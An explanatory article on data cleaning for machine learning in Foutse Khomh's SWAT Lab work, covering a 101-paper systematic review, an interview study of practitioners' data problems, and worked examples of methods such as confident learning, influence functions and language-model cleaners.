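# Data cleaning and data quality for machine learning in the work of Foutse Khomh's group

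## The group's two studies and how the literature review was made

Data cleaning means finding errors in a dataset and repairing or removing them. Database researchers have worked on it for decades, and interest has grown with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples instead of engineers writing them. The resulting model depends heavily on those examples, so errors in them tend to make it worse.

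Foutse Khomh leads the SoftWare Analytics and Technologies (SWAT) Lab, a software engineering group at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering university in Canada. The group has studied this problem from two sides. Khomh is a full professor, holds a Canada Research Chair on trustworthy intelligent software systems and is the university's director of research and innovation, according to Polytechnique Montréal's staff directory entry, *Foutse Khomh*. The lab develops techniques for building, maintaining and deploying software that relies heavily on AI or cloud computing. Besides its work on data, it has published on bugs in deep learning frameworks, the security of code that AI assistants write and the testing of robots in simulation.

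Programmers write the logic of ordinary software, but a machine learning model learns its logic from data, so a wrong entry in the data can do the same damage as a wrong line of code. Khomh (2026), in the lecture slides *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, accordingly divides the health of a system into data health, model health and code health, and lists noisy labels alongside coding errors among the things that can go wrong.

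Other work on testing takes the same view. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) places bugs in three components: the data, the learning program and the framework the program runs on. It counts as data bugs not only biased labels and records planted by an attacker, but also datasets that are too small or don't resemble the data the model will later receive. Houssem Ben Braiek and Khomh, in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), trace possible faults from data preparation to the model in use, and point out that it is hard to reason about the behaviour of a program that learns from examples.

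Data errors are also hard to notice. A coding fault often stops a program, while a model trained on bad data usually runs without an error message but predicts badly. One of Khomh's slides reads "Most ML bugs are invisible" and gives out-of-order labels as the example. Suppose a program shuffles the photographs in a training set but not the list of labels. Every step still runs, and the only symptom is poor accuracy, which could have many other causes.

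*Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (2024), a later paper that Khomh co-wrote, cites an earlier count in which data bugs were the largest category, at 26% of all bugs in deep learning systems. That count could include only the bugs that somebody noticed, so the true share may well be higher if data errors are as hard to see as the slides suggest.

### Records, features, labels and errors

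A small invented table is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A bank wants a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and it has these past cases:

| Row | Name | City | Age | Occupation | Repaid the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amina Diallo | Montreal | 41 | Engineer | Yes |
| 2 | Luc Tremblay | Montrael | 29 | Teacher | Yes |
| 3 | Rosa Conti | Ottawa | 35 | Nurse | No |
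| 4 | A. Diallo | Montreal | 41 | Engineer | Yes |
| 5 | Peter Novak | Toronto | | Driver | No |

Each row is a record. The values the model reads (city, age, occupation) are the record's features, and the last column is the label, the answer the model should learn to give. The table contains four data errors. Row 2 has a misspelled city, which a model will treat as a different place from Montreal. Row 3 has the wrong label because, in this example, the bank's ledger shows that Rosa Conti did repay. Row 4 repeats row 1 under a shorter name, so the model would count one customer twice. Row 5 is missing an age.

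From the table alone, a reader can spot only two of these errors, the odd spelling and the empty cell. A reader could reasonably suspect the duplicate, but two 41-year-old engineers in Montreal could both have the surname Diallo. Nothing in row 3 shows that its label is wrong, so someone has to check the ledger, or a method has to infer from many similar customers that the label is unlikely.

Data cleaning can involve machine learning in two ways. The bank may clean the table so that its loan model works better, which is cleaning for machine learning. It may also train a separate model to find the misspelled cities, which is machine learning for cleaning. When the bank does both, the loan model is called the downstream model because it learns from the cleaned table.

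Researchers usually score a method that looks for errors with three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the method flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 50 of a table's 1,000 cells are wrong and a method flags 40 cells, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 30/40 (75%), its recall is 30/50 (60%), and its F1 is about 67%. Accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a method that flagged nothing would be right about 950 of the 1,000 cells, or 95%, without finding any errors.

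### Two studies of data quality

The group's main work on the subject consists of two papers, both published in journals in 2024 according to the SWAT Lab's publication list. For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners about what goes wrong in software in which a trained model is one component among others. The second paper, by Pierre-Olivier Côté, Amin Nikanjam, Nafisa Ahmed, Dmytro Humeniuk and Khomh in the journal *Automated Software Engineering*, systematically reviews 101 research papers on data cleaning with and for machine learning.

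In a systematic review, unlike an ordinary survey, the researchers set rules for searching and selecting papers and publish them, so that others can repeat the procedure and see where it might be biased. These rules determine what the review can be evidence for.

### From 14,254 search results to 101 papers

The authors collected their papers on 17 October 2022, searching six databases for work published from 2016 to 2022. The searches returned 14,254 entries. Removing duplicates and pruning the results left 2,968. The authors describe this step as covering six years of Google Scholar results, but 2016 to 2022 inclusive spans seven calendar years.

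The inclusion and exclusion criteria then cut the 2,968 papers to 124. The review covers tabular data, images and English text. It leaves out attacks carried through data, such as the planted records that *Machine Learning Testing* counts among data bugs. It also leaves out label-noise robust learning, which changes the learning algorithm so that it tolerates wrong labels. Like cleaning, these methods aim for a better model, but they leave the errors in the dataset. When in doubt at this stage, the authors kept a paper, and a second researcher then went through the list to remove any that did not belong.

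The 124 papers then went through a quality check. A reviewer gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on seven questions:

- whether the paper defines its objective clearly
- whether it defines the context of the research
- whether it brings value to academia or industry
- whether it states its findings clearly and supports them with results
- whether it mentions and analyses its limitations
- whether it defines and justifies its method
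- whether it does the same for its experiment

The maximum score was 14, and a paper failed the first review if it scored below 7. Two further questions tested relevance by asking whether the paper offers a way to find or fix errors in a machine learning dataset, and whether it offers a way to find or fix data errors using machine learning. A paper that scored zero on both also failed. A second reviewer then scored every paper that had failed, and the paper was excluded if both reviewers agreed. If they disagreed, they discussed the paper, and a third reviewer decided any cases they could not resolve. This step removed 44 papers and left 80.

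The passing score was moderate. A paper could pass with one point on every question, or with full marks on four questions and zero on the other three, even if one of those three was the question on limitations. The questions mostly cover how well a paper explains and supports its work. None covers whether others have reproduced the result, or whether the errors in the experiment occurred naturally or were added to clean data by the researchers. Inclusion in the review therefore indicates that a paper is relevant and reasonably well reported, but it provides only limited evidence of how well the paper's method would work on another organisation's data.

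The last 21 of the 101 papers came from snowballing, which means following references from papers already selected. The authors wrote a script that fetched citations from Google Scholar, considered every paper that at least two of the first 80 had cited, and applied the same criteria and quality questions as before.

About a fifth of the papers in the final set are ones the earlier steps had missed. The authors list missing keywords as a threat to their review and snowballing as the remedy. Snowballing clearly helped, but it has its own biases. Papers need time to gather citations, so work from 2021 and 2022 was less likely to be found this way. Papers also tend to cite others on the same task, so snowballing is likely to add the most papers where the first search had already found the most.

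The researchers then extracted the same items from each paper, including the kind of error it addresses, its datasets and models, the methods it uses for comparison, its results and its limitations. They published the scores, the extracted data and the list of papers left after each step, so readers can look up any exclusion they doubt. They did less to guard against misreading papers. Reviewers who felt unsure of a paper asked a colleague to read it, and one researcher compared the finished descriptions with the papers' abstracts. Checking against an abstract would catch a gross misunderstanding but probably not a mistake about the details of how a method works.

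### Six cleaning tasks and their shares

The literature review groups the papers into six tasks by the kind of error each one is meant to fix. The table shows these tasks beside the rows of the bank's table.

| Task | What it deals with | Example in the bank's table | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature cleaning | Wrong feature values | Row 2 | 34% |
| Label cleaning | Wrong labels | Row 3 | 32% |
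| Entity matching | Records that refer to the same real-world thing | Rows 1 and 4 | 18% |
| Outlier detection | Records so unlike the rest that a different process may have produced them | None | 8% |
| Holistic cleaning | More than one kind of error at a time | Rows 2 to 5 together | 4% |
| Imputation | Missing values | Row 5 | 3% |

A further 2% of the papers present a method that can be adapted to several tasks but handles them one at a time, so the authors count it separately from holistic cleaning. (The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.) The bank's table has no outlier, but it would have one if a software tester had entered an imaginary customer to try out the application form and nobody had deleted the entry. Outliers need not be errors, since an unusual customer may be real, and deleting that record would remove true information from the dataset.

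The search terms made papers on labels easier to find than papers on missing values, so the tenfold difference in their shares doesn't show how researchers divided their effort. The terms included "label cleaning" and "confident learning" (a technique that uses a model's own predicted probabilities to estimate which labels are wrong), but not "imputation", "entity matching" or "outlier detection". A paper on wrong labels could match the query with the usual name for its subject, while a paper on missing values had to match a more general phrase or be found later through citations. The review cites separate surveys of imputation, outlier detection and neural networks for entity matching, so a sizeable literature on these tasks exists outside the 101 papers.

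The shares are a better guide to how much evidence supports each part of the review. With 101 papers, one percentage point is about one paper. The review's findings on feature cleaning and label cleaning each draw on more than thirty papers. Its findings on imputation draw on three, which is too few to say which approach works best in general.

Tables are the most common type of data across the whole set of papers, and papers on entity matching use almost nothing else. Papers on label cleaning use the widest mix of data types. University researchers alone wrote 74% of the papers, mixed teams from universities and companies wrote 21%, and company teams wrote 5%. The authors believe that their findings generalise, given their scope and selection criteria, but they did not test this, and a sample with so few company papers is a weak basis for conclusions about cleaning in industry.

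The date of the search also limits the review. The authors acknowledge that they missed relevant work published after they collected their papers, and they suggest that others repeat the study. Although the journal's date is 2024, the search closed about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the authors could mention only among their ideas for future research. Some of the 101 papers use language models to clean data, but only models from 2022 or earlier.

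## What goes wrong with data in working systems

The group's interview study, which Côté and colleagues published in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, deals with the data problems that engineers actually meet.

### The interviews, the survey and the original plan

Côté and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners between July 2022 and February 2023. Fourteen worked for MoovAI, a Montreal consultancy that develops machine learning systems for other companies. The researchers found nearly all the others by searching GitHub for users who described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers. They dropped five interviews under rules that excluded people with no professional experience in machine learning and conversations made unintelligible by a language barrier. The revised preprint is based on the remaining 37. Almost two-thirds of these interviewees were data scientists,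 and ten had less than three years' experience with machine learning.

Two interviewers began each conversation with an open question about quality problems, then went through the work stage by stage, from collecting data to maintaining a model in use. Two researchers marked passages in each transcript with short tags such as "incorrect labels", and a third settled disagreements. The team stopped interviewing when nothing new came up. In April and May 2023, it surveyed 21 practitioners, who rated how often they faced each of 18 problems on a scale from 1 to 5.

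The study departed from its original plan in several ways. Côté and colleagues had submitted the plan as a registered report, a format in which reviewers judge a study's design before there are results, and the software maintenance conference ICSME accepted it in 2022. They aimed for at least 50 interviews, including at least 25 at MoovAI, and a survey of MoovAI's clients. They expected about 15 interviewees from question-and-answer sites and Reddit, but nobody from either replied. The plan did not include GitHub.

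The change cut MoovAI's share of the interviews from about half to a third. But the survey's recipients included other MoovAI employees and the authors' personal contacts, so some of the people who checked the findings may have been colleagues of those who supplied them. MoovAI also paid for part of the study and was looking for better tools to assess models. The authors declare no conflict of interest.

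### The most common data problems

The researchers sorted the data problems into categories from two published lists of data quality properties, and counted how many interviewees had met each one. These were the most common:

| Problem | Interviewees (of 37) |
|---|---|
| Missing values | 16 |
| Inaccurate feature values | 12 |
| Data that do not represent the cases the model meets, mostly because of changes over time | 11 |
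| Wrong labels | 9 |
| Missing documentation | 9 |
| Duplicate records | 8 |
| Badly formatted values | 6 |

Missing values come first in the table, although only three papers in the group's literature review deal with filling them in. The order of the rows is less certain than it looks, because some differ by only one or two people and grouping the problems differently would change the result. For example, inaccurate feature values and wrong labels together affected 17 people, one more than missing values, and the authors call these two the most mentioned problems when they recommend research topics. They added the question of which data problems are most common after registering their protocol. The survey did not ask about most of the problems in the table, so those counts come only from the interviews.

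Interviewees could also report only the errors they had noticed. A wrong label is harder to spot than an empty cell, so the interviews probably understate wrong labels more than missing values. They may understate bias too. None of the reported problems fell under biased data or biased labelling, but that is weak evidence that the interviewees' datasets were unbiased.

Missing documentation makes other errors harder to judge. One interviewee described data in which the value "none" could mean that there was nothing to record or that somebody had forgotten to record it. If the bank's form had a field for a second applicant, an empty cell there would usually be correct, and filling it in would add an applicant who does not exist. One team tried to prevent such confusion by requiring members to document every dataset they stored and estimate its quality, but dropped the rule because it was too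 much work.

Teams also struggle to judge the overall quality of a dataset, which they need to know before they can say whether a project is feasible or how much cleaning it will take. Judging it requires knowledge of the field the data comes from, and takes longer when the dataset is large. Asked for the most pressing problem in machine learning, one interviewee wished for a way to "push one button and understand the data quality". Another had tried several tools and found them so slow to use that it was easier to throw out suspicious records, a shortcut that may also discard correct ones.

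In the survey, 10 of the 12 people who rated this problem called it frequent (a 4 or a 5), the highest share for any of the 18 problems. But nine people skipped the question, and no other question had more than three blanks. As a share of all 21 respondents, unreliable external data providers rank first, with 14 people calling them frequent.

The interviewees offered no way to make a dataset's quality easier to judge. The authors suggest using data visualisation and automatic error detectors to get a rough idea of it. They also suggest two ways to find out whether a dataset is good enough without measuring its quality. A team can let software choose and train a model on the data and see how well the model predicts, or estimate the lowest error rate that any model could reach on the data. A bad result from either method would not show whether the data are full of errors or the task is hard.

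### Manual and automated collection

The errors in a dataset depend partly on how a team collected it. People who enter data by hand sometimes misspell a word (as in row 2 of the bank's table), paste in the wrong value or misread an image. They also interpret things differently. One interviewee pointed out that a temperature one person finds hot is mild to another. And they write the same thing in different ways, for example by using a comma or a point before the decimals, or two names for one object. Clear instructions can reduce differences in interpretation and format, but even a careful person will sometimes make a slip. Manual collection is also slow, which makes it hard to keep a dataset up to date.

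Automated collection avoids most of these errors because a program records every case the same way. Its problems are usually breakdowns. Four interviewees had trouble with scrapers, programs that copy data from web pages and can stop working when a page changes even slightly. Three had sensors that failed or sent inaccurate readings, and three had scheduled data-processing jobs that failed.

Systematic noise consists of errors that follow a pattern. A faulty sensor, for example, can make every reading wrong in the same way until somebody notices, whereas a misspelled word affects one record. Systematic noise is a particular problem for machine learning because a model can learn the pattern as if it were real. People can cause it too, for example when someone misunderstands a labelling rule and mislabels thousands of images.

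Nine interviewees described problems in tables and six described problems in images. All the image problems involved labels, while most of the table problems involved values. The researchers could not confidently assign any problem to another type of data, such as text, so the study provides little evidence of how often problems occur in other types.

### How bad data make a system undependable

Software that uses a trained model can become unreliable even if nobody changes the code, because the model works well only while the data it receives resemble the data it learned from. Eight interviewees had seen predictions get worse because of unstable data sources, and two had systems that sometimes could not deliver predictions. If the code that prepares data for a model has no rule for an empty cell, or for text where there should be a number, the model may predict badly or the whole system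 may crash.

Some systems have a data problem from the first day. Two interviewees had seen models tested with information that would not be available when the model had to make a prediction, so the test results were better than the model could achieve in use. Another interviewee had built a simulation of the live system without allowing for a delay in the data, so the model in use had to predict further ahead than its makers had expected. Two teams had found test data mixed in with real data. For example, a tester might leave an imaginary customer in a bank's table.

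These accounts depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and an inexperienced engineer may mistake a personal error for a general problem. To guard against this, the authors compared the interviews with MoovAI's knowledge of similar cases. That may catch a mistaken account, but it does not correct for MoovAI's own weight in the sample. The remedies below also come from practitioners. The authors did not measure how well any of them works, and they recommend that as a topic for research.

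**Changed records.** One interviewee's model used data from a weather service that, without notice, corrected old readings spoiled by a broken sensor. The new figures were more accurate, but the model had been trained on the old ones. Anyone who then tried to reproduce one of the model's earlier mistakes would get different data for the same dates. Four interviewees had dealt with providers that altered historical data, and three with providers that changed a unit or a format, such as the date format.

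One interviewee temporarily stores each record that a model uses so that the team can repeat a faulty prediction with exactly the same input. The copies take up a lot of space, and once they are deleted, the team can't reproduce bugs that surface later. Another interviewee tried a version control system for data, which keeps earlier versions of a dataset, but abandoned it after a few weeks because it required too much effort and the managers saw no value in it.

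**Unreliable providers.** External providers also go offline or change the interface that customers use to fetch data. As one interviewee said, "their job is not to provide ML-ready data", and most of their customers can tolerate an occasional outage. But a system that needs the data for its next prediction has to wait or use a substitute value, which may be wrong.

Two interviewees fetched the same information from more than one provider, which let them compare the values and carry on when one source failed. However, a comparison doesn't show which source is right, and one of these interviewees also reported discrepancies when combining data from different sources. Four interviewees preferred to avoid sources they considered unreliable, even though this meant losing any useful information those sources held. In one project, when a source failed, the team told users that the predictions might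 be worse than usual.

**Unnoticed failures.** In another case a scheduled job failed, and nobody noticed for several days because the team was not monitoring it. Meanwhile the model trained only on old data. Four interviewees described automatic checks that send an alert when something is wrong with a data source. One of the four warned that clients may shut the system down if there are too many alerts.

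The team whose job had failed also rolled back to an earlier version of the model when its latest training data were poor, and kept that version until it had fixed the source of the poor data. Rollback limits the damage only after someone has spotted the fault, and the earlier model has not been trained on recent data.

**Drift.** Data may also change as the world changes. Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of the features X in the records the system receives. Concept drift is a change in the function F that maps X to the label Y. The bank would have data drift if many more young people began to apply for loans. It would have concept drift if interest rates rose and the kind of customer who used to repay began to default.

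Teams usually respond by monitoring the model and retraining it on the latest data. During the COVID-19 pandemic this was not enough for two interviewees, because their old data no longer fitted the situation and they had too few new records to train on. One of them could only wait for more. A bank might have to wait even longer, since it takes months or years to learn whether a borrower has repaid. Retraining can also fail when data are plentiful. If occupation no longer helps predict who will repay, a new model that relies on it will not recover the old performance.

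**Annotation drift.** The way data is labelled can change even when the thing being labelled does not. Côté and colleagues call this annotation drift, and their interviewees had seen it when a team replaced members or changed its labelling procedure. Suppose one bank employee labels a loan repaid two months late as repaid, and her successor does not. In the data this looks like concept drift, although customers are behaving as before. Retraining on the newer labels would make the model follow the successor's habit.

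Two interviewees recommended a standard procedure with clear guidelines for the people who collect data. Such rules keep labels consistent when staff change, but if the rules change, old labels become inconsistent with new ones and the team has to convert them to the new standard. One interviewee lost a lot of data because nobody had converted the old labels.

### Tracing a fault to another team's data

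Data managed by another team, even in the same company, may cause a model's predictions to go wrong. The team responsible for the model then has to persuade the data's owners, who have other priorities, to investigate. Ten of the 20 survey respondents who rated this problem gave it the highest possible score for frequency, and the interviewees had no remedy for it. The authors suggest that companies show data teams how models depend on their work, agree on which bugs to fix first, and employ engineers who understand both the models and their data sources. A company can't impose any of this on an outside provider, so the authors advise checking the quality of a provider's customer support before depending on its data.

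Khomh has continued to study the relationship between data and models. The SWAT Lab's publication list includes *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) and *Mock Deep Testing: Toward Separate Development of Data and Models for Deep Learning* (2025), both written with Ruchira Manke, Mohammad Wardat and Hridesh Rajan. The second paper's title suggests a goal that would help the teams in the interviews. If they could develop and test data and models separately, they would find it easier to tell which of the two caused a bad prediction.

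## Choosing a method for each kind of data error

*Data Cleaning and Machine Learning* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), the group's literature review, describes many cleaning methods for each kind of data error. A team's choice among them depends partly on what it can supply, such as checked examples or rules the data should follow, and partly on whether the errors are scattered or share a pattern.

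### Wrong feature values

Most feature cleaning methods in the review use a model that receives a row and predicts whether a cell is wrong, or what it should contain. Researchers also compute clues for the model, such as how rare a cell's value is or what format it has. One method replaces characters with symbols for their type, so that "400$" becomes "nnns" and an entry in an unusual format stands out. In a full-sized version of the bank's table, "Montrael" would stand out because thousands of rows would contain "Montreal" and only a few would contain the misspelling.

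No single tool finds every error, so some researchers run several simple tools and train a second model to combine their output. One tool might check a rule, such as that a customer in Tokyo must live in Japan, while another looks for extreme numbers. The second model learns which combinations of flags usually indicate a real error. For repairs, it selects the most likely value from the tools' suggestions. For "Montrael", one tool might suggest "Montreal" based on a similar past correction, and another might suggest the most common city in the column. Tools that catch the same errors can make the second model less accurate, because it counts the same evidence twice. Visengeriyeva and Abedjan (2018) avoided this by grouping tools with similar output and keeping the best one in each group.

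Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learned from sentences, so the user first has to turn each row into text. Narayan and colleagues (2022) put each column's name before its value, as in "City: Montreal", because a bare "41" could be an age or a house number. They then asked the model whether the row contained an error. Tang and colleagues (2020) hid a cell, had a transformer predict it from the rest of the row, and treated a mismatch as an error. This method suits values that the rest of the row determines, such as the country when the city is given, better than values like a customer's name.

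An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and rebuilds the row from them. These numbers can hold only patterns that many rows share, so the network rebuilds ordinary rows well and odd ones badly. Liu and colleagues (2022) flagged the rows with the largest rebuilding errors early in training, before the network could learn to rebuild the erroneous rows too. The network may also rebuild an unusual but correct row badly.

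Other methods leave the repair to a person and only choose which records that person should see. One checks values against Wikipedia, which could reveal a city in the wrong country but not a customer's wrong age. Krishnan and colleagues (2016) estimated how much correcting each record would change the downstream model, and put the records with the largest expected changes first. This saves effort, but errors that hardly affect that model stay in the dataset and may matter to someone who uses it for another purpose.

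| Approach | Labelled examples | Rules and set-up | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of simple tools | 10 to 20 in the most economical systems | Often rules for the particular dataset, and settings for each tool | Grows with the number of tools; one system, HoloClean, took over six hours on two million records |
| Transformer that answers questions | None to about 10 | Little, since one prompt format suits many tables | Grows with the number of rows or cells the model reads |
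| Autoencoder | None | A network to train on the table itself | Mostly the training |
| Ranking for human review | Corrections that the reviewer makes along the way | An outside source to check against, or a downstream model | Mostly the reviewer's time |

Autoencoders require the least human input, but the review found them less accurate than methods that learn from a few examples, so a team that can check even 20 rows by hand has better options.

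### Wrong labels

Label cleaning methods use four kinds of clue: a model's confidence in a record's label, its loss on that record during training, the effect of removing or changing the record, and the record's distance from others with the same label.

The simplest sign that a record may be mislabeled is that a model trained on the dataset assigns a low probability to its given label. The difficulty is deciding how low the probability must be to flag the record. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets a separate threshold for each label.

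Their method begins with cross-validation. It splits the data into, for example, four parts, trains a model on three and predicts label probabilities for the fourth, then repeats this until every record has probabilities from a model that did not train on it. Each label's threshold is the average probability of that label among the records that carry it. If a record's probability for a label reaches that label's threshold, the method treats it as the record's true label. If more than one label reaches its threshold, the method chooses the one with the highest probability.

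Suppose the bank has eight loans, four labelled Yes (repaid) and four labelled No:

| Given label | P(Yes) | P(No) | Method counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | No (flagged) |
| No | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| No | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| No | 0.4 | 0.6 | Not counted |
| No | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not counted |

The thresholds are:

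Yes: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65

No: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.70

The fourth record is labeled Yes, but its P(No) of 0.8 is above the No threshold, so the method flags it. The method leaves the last two records out of the count because they reach neither threshold.

The method then estimates how many labels in the whole dataset are wrong. It counted three of the four Yes labels as right and one as wrong. It counted only two of the four No labels, both as right, so it scales that count up to four. The estimate is that one label in eight, or 12.5%, is wrong.

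A simpler rule would flag every record whose predicted label differs from its given label. If the last record had a P(Yes) of 0.55, this rule would flag it, but confident learning would not, because 0.55 is below the Yes threshold. The thresholds also correct for a model's overconfidence about one label, because the model's high probabilities for that label raise its threshold.

Confident learning fails if the model has learned the errors, which can happen when it overfits and memorises individual records. If the model had memorised the fourth loan and gave it a P(Yes) of 0.95, the loan would not look suspicious. Cross-validation guards against this because it scores each record with a model that was not trained on that record's label.

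Training a model on three parts of the data and predicting the labels of the fourth does not guard against systematic noise. Suppose a clerk misread a rule and labelled every driver's loan No, even the loans that drivers repaid. Any three parts contain many drivers labelled No, so the model confidently predicts No for the drivers in the fourth. The wrong labels then look like the most reliable in the dataset. Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. However, they assumed that the chance of a mistake depends only on a record's true label. The clerk's mistakes also depend on occupation, so the proof does not cover them.

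Confident learning did much better in one recent test than in another. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), its estimates of the error rate on 5,000 training examples were between 70% and 101% of the true rate, and 92% to 97% of the records it flagged were wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, had weaker results. Reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of 40,000 test pages, while confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of labels were wrong, depending on which of eleven models supplied the probabilities. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the labels the reviewers questioned.

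The most accurate of the eleven models found the smallest share, 10.5%, possibly because it had learned the collection's labelling mistakes along with its correct labels. The simpler rule found more, 23.5% to 38.4%, but about half or more of its flags were false alarms. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) likewise reports that confident learning gains precision but loses much recall, particularly when wrong labels have weakened the model. A team can therefore use confident learning's flags to choose which records to check first, but not to measure how many labels are wrong. To estimate that number, someone should check a random sample by hand, including records the method did not flag.

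Loss measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training reduces it. A common formula is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The flagged loan has a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, compared with about 0.1 for a loan whose label has a probability of 0.9. At any one moment, high loss and low confidence identify the same records. Loss-based methods get more information by tracking the loss over time, because neural networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Huang and colleagues (2019) averaged each record's loss over several rounds of training, and sharply raised the learning rate between rounds so that the network would unlearn what it had memorised. Some methods replace suspicious labels with the model's own predictions and train again, which saves reviewers time but can add the model's mistakes to the dataset.

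Distance-based methods compare a record with others that have the same label, or with a prototype for the whole class, and flag it if it lies too far away. Comparing a record only with its nearest neighbours works badly when many of them are also mislabelled. Bagherzadeh and Sadoghi Yazdi (2017) therefore also measured how well the record fits the class as a whole. Both measures can flag a rare but correct record.

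### Tracing bad predictions back to records

The remaining clue is a record's effect on the downstream model. If the model predicts better on trustworthy test data once a record is gone, or once its label is different, the label is probably wrong. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model once for every record. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Let q be a quantity the team cares about, such as the model's error on test data. Removing record z changes it by roughly

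change in q ≈ ∇q · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The term ∇ℓ(z) describes how strongly, and in which direction, record z pulls on the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). H describes how firmly the full training set holds the parameters in place, and ∇q describes how q changes when the parameters change. The original method's theory holds only for models whose loss has a single minimum, which excludes most neural networks. Later versions cover some other models.

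This approach also fails on systematic noise if q is the ordinary test error. Removing one mislabelled driver barely changes the model, because all the other drivers are mislabelled in the same way. *Complaint-Driven Training Data Debugging at Interactive Speeds* (Flokas, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by letting a person choose what q measures. The person files a complaint about an output, and the system ranks the training records by how much removing each would help resolve the complaint.

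At the bank, a loan officer who knows that most drivers repay might see that the model predicts few will. The officer could then complain that the predicted number is too low. Every mislabelled driver lowers that number, if only slightly, so these drivers should rise towards the top of the list. The officer does not have to know which labels are wrong, or even that labels are the cause.

Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020) presented the first version of the system in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*. They describe a marketing company that collects training data from its customers' online shops. When a shop renames a product category, the retrained model can underestimate how many shoppers will leave, and the shop sees an odd drop on a chart. In their experiments, large numbers of systematic errors misled methods that ignored complaints, and in some settings these methods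 found none of the bad records.

The early version took more than a minute to trace a complaint through a network with 1.5 million parameters. Flokas and colleagues cut this to about 10 milliseconds by doing up to half an hour of calculation in advance. They also let users repair records instead of deleting them. This matters when an error affects most of a small group, because if the bank deleted every mislabelled driver, the model would have few drivers left to learn from.

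Complaints work only if somebody notices a bad output and has a good idea of what it should have been. They were also more accurate when the output was badly wrong, so both the person and the system may miss an error that shifts predictions only slightly.

### Duplicates, outliers and missing values

Entity matching usually has two steps. The first, blocking, sorts rows into groups, and the second closely compares only rows within the same group. Blocking is needed because large tables contain too many pairs to compare closely. Even 1,000 rows make 499,500 pairs, which ten equal groups would reduce to 49,500. A simple rule might group customers by postcode, but if Amina Diallo moved to a different postcode between her two applications, the bank would never compare her two records.

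The second step decides whether each remaining pair matches. Many methods turn the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when meanings are similar. This helps with spelling variants but can confuse different products, such as a "6-foot sandwich" and a "12-foot sandwich". Comparing individual words separates these products, but it also treats "Montreal" and "Montrael" as different. In one comparison that the review cites, transformers beat older neural networks on the hardest datasets by an average of 27.5% in F1. More recently, *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on matching records from sanctions data. Without examples to learn from, it reached an F1 of 94.05%, compared with 91.33% for the rule-based matcher in everyday use. Most of the gain came from fewer false matches.

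Outlier detection methods look for records that are improbable under a statistical model, far from their neighbours, or flagged by a trained classifier. One comparison in the review favoured isolation forest for its accuracy, speed and ability to handle large datasets. This method splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. A person should still check each outlier before deleting it.

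Imputation methods estimate a missing value from similar records or from the other columns. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) compares language models with traditional methods on 29 datasets. Leading language models such as Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat the traditional methods on real, openly available data. On artificial data, they did worse than MICE, a standard method that predicts each incomplete column from the others, probably because language models draw on general knowledge about the world, which does not help when the columns have no real meaning.

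### Language models as data cleaners

Côté and colleagues concluded that transformers usually did best at feature cleaning and entity matching. They cited Narayan and colleagues, whose model beat earlier error detectors when given only ten examples, but also noted that simpler methods did better on some datasets. This conclusion rests on papers from October 2022 or earlier, and the models and tests have changed since.

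In early 2025, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz planted errors in three datasets and gave four language models a programming tool to clean them with (*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*). The models could correct values that made no sense within a row, but they rarely checked for patterns across rows. In a table of hotel reservations, the researchers had added 10 to every 2016 booking lead time, and none of the models detected this systematic noise in a feature. The error was also hard for people. A data scientist who spent an hour on the same table did not improve the downstream model. The four language models are now well behind the best, so their failures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

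Some newer systems have a language model write rules or code once, so that it doesn't have to read every cell. *TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small sample of rows that a person has corrected. The language model writes a program of proposed repairs, each with a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the program changes a cell. For flight times, the program might turn "730" and "07:30 AM" into "07:30" but leave ambiguous entries alone. Ordinary software runs the program on the sample, scores it and returns the failures to the model for another attempt. The best version then cleans the full table, and later tables with the same columns, without further use of the model. TabClean had a higher F1 than rival systems on five of six benchmarks.

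Public benchmarks contain well-known hospitals and films, however, so a model may repair a cell from memory. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested this by replacing the names in benchmark tables with invented ones while keeping the errors in the same places. On a table of American hospitals, they obtained these F1 scores for repairing names, addresses and other identifying details:

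| System | Real names | Invented names from English words | Invented names from syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20 rows at a time | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, 20 rows at a time | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Baran, whole table | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
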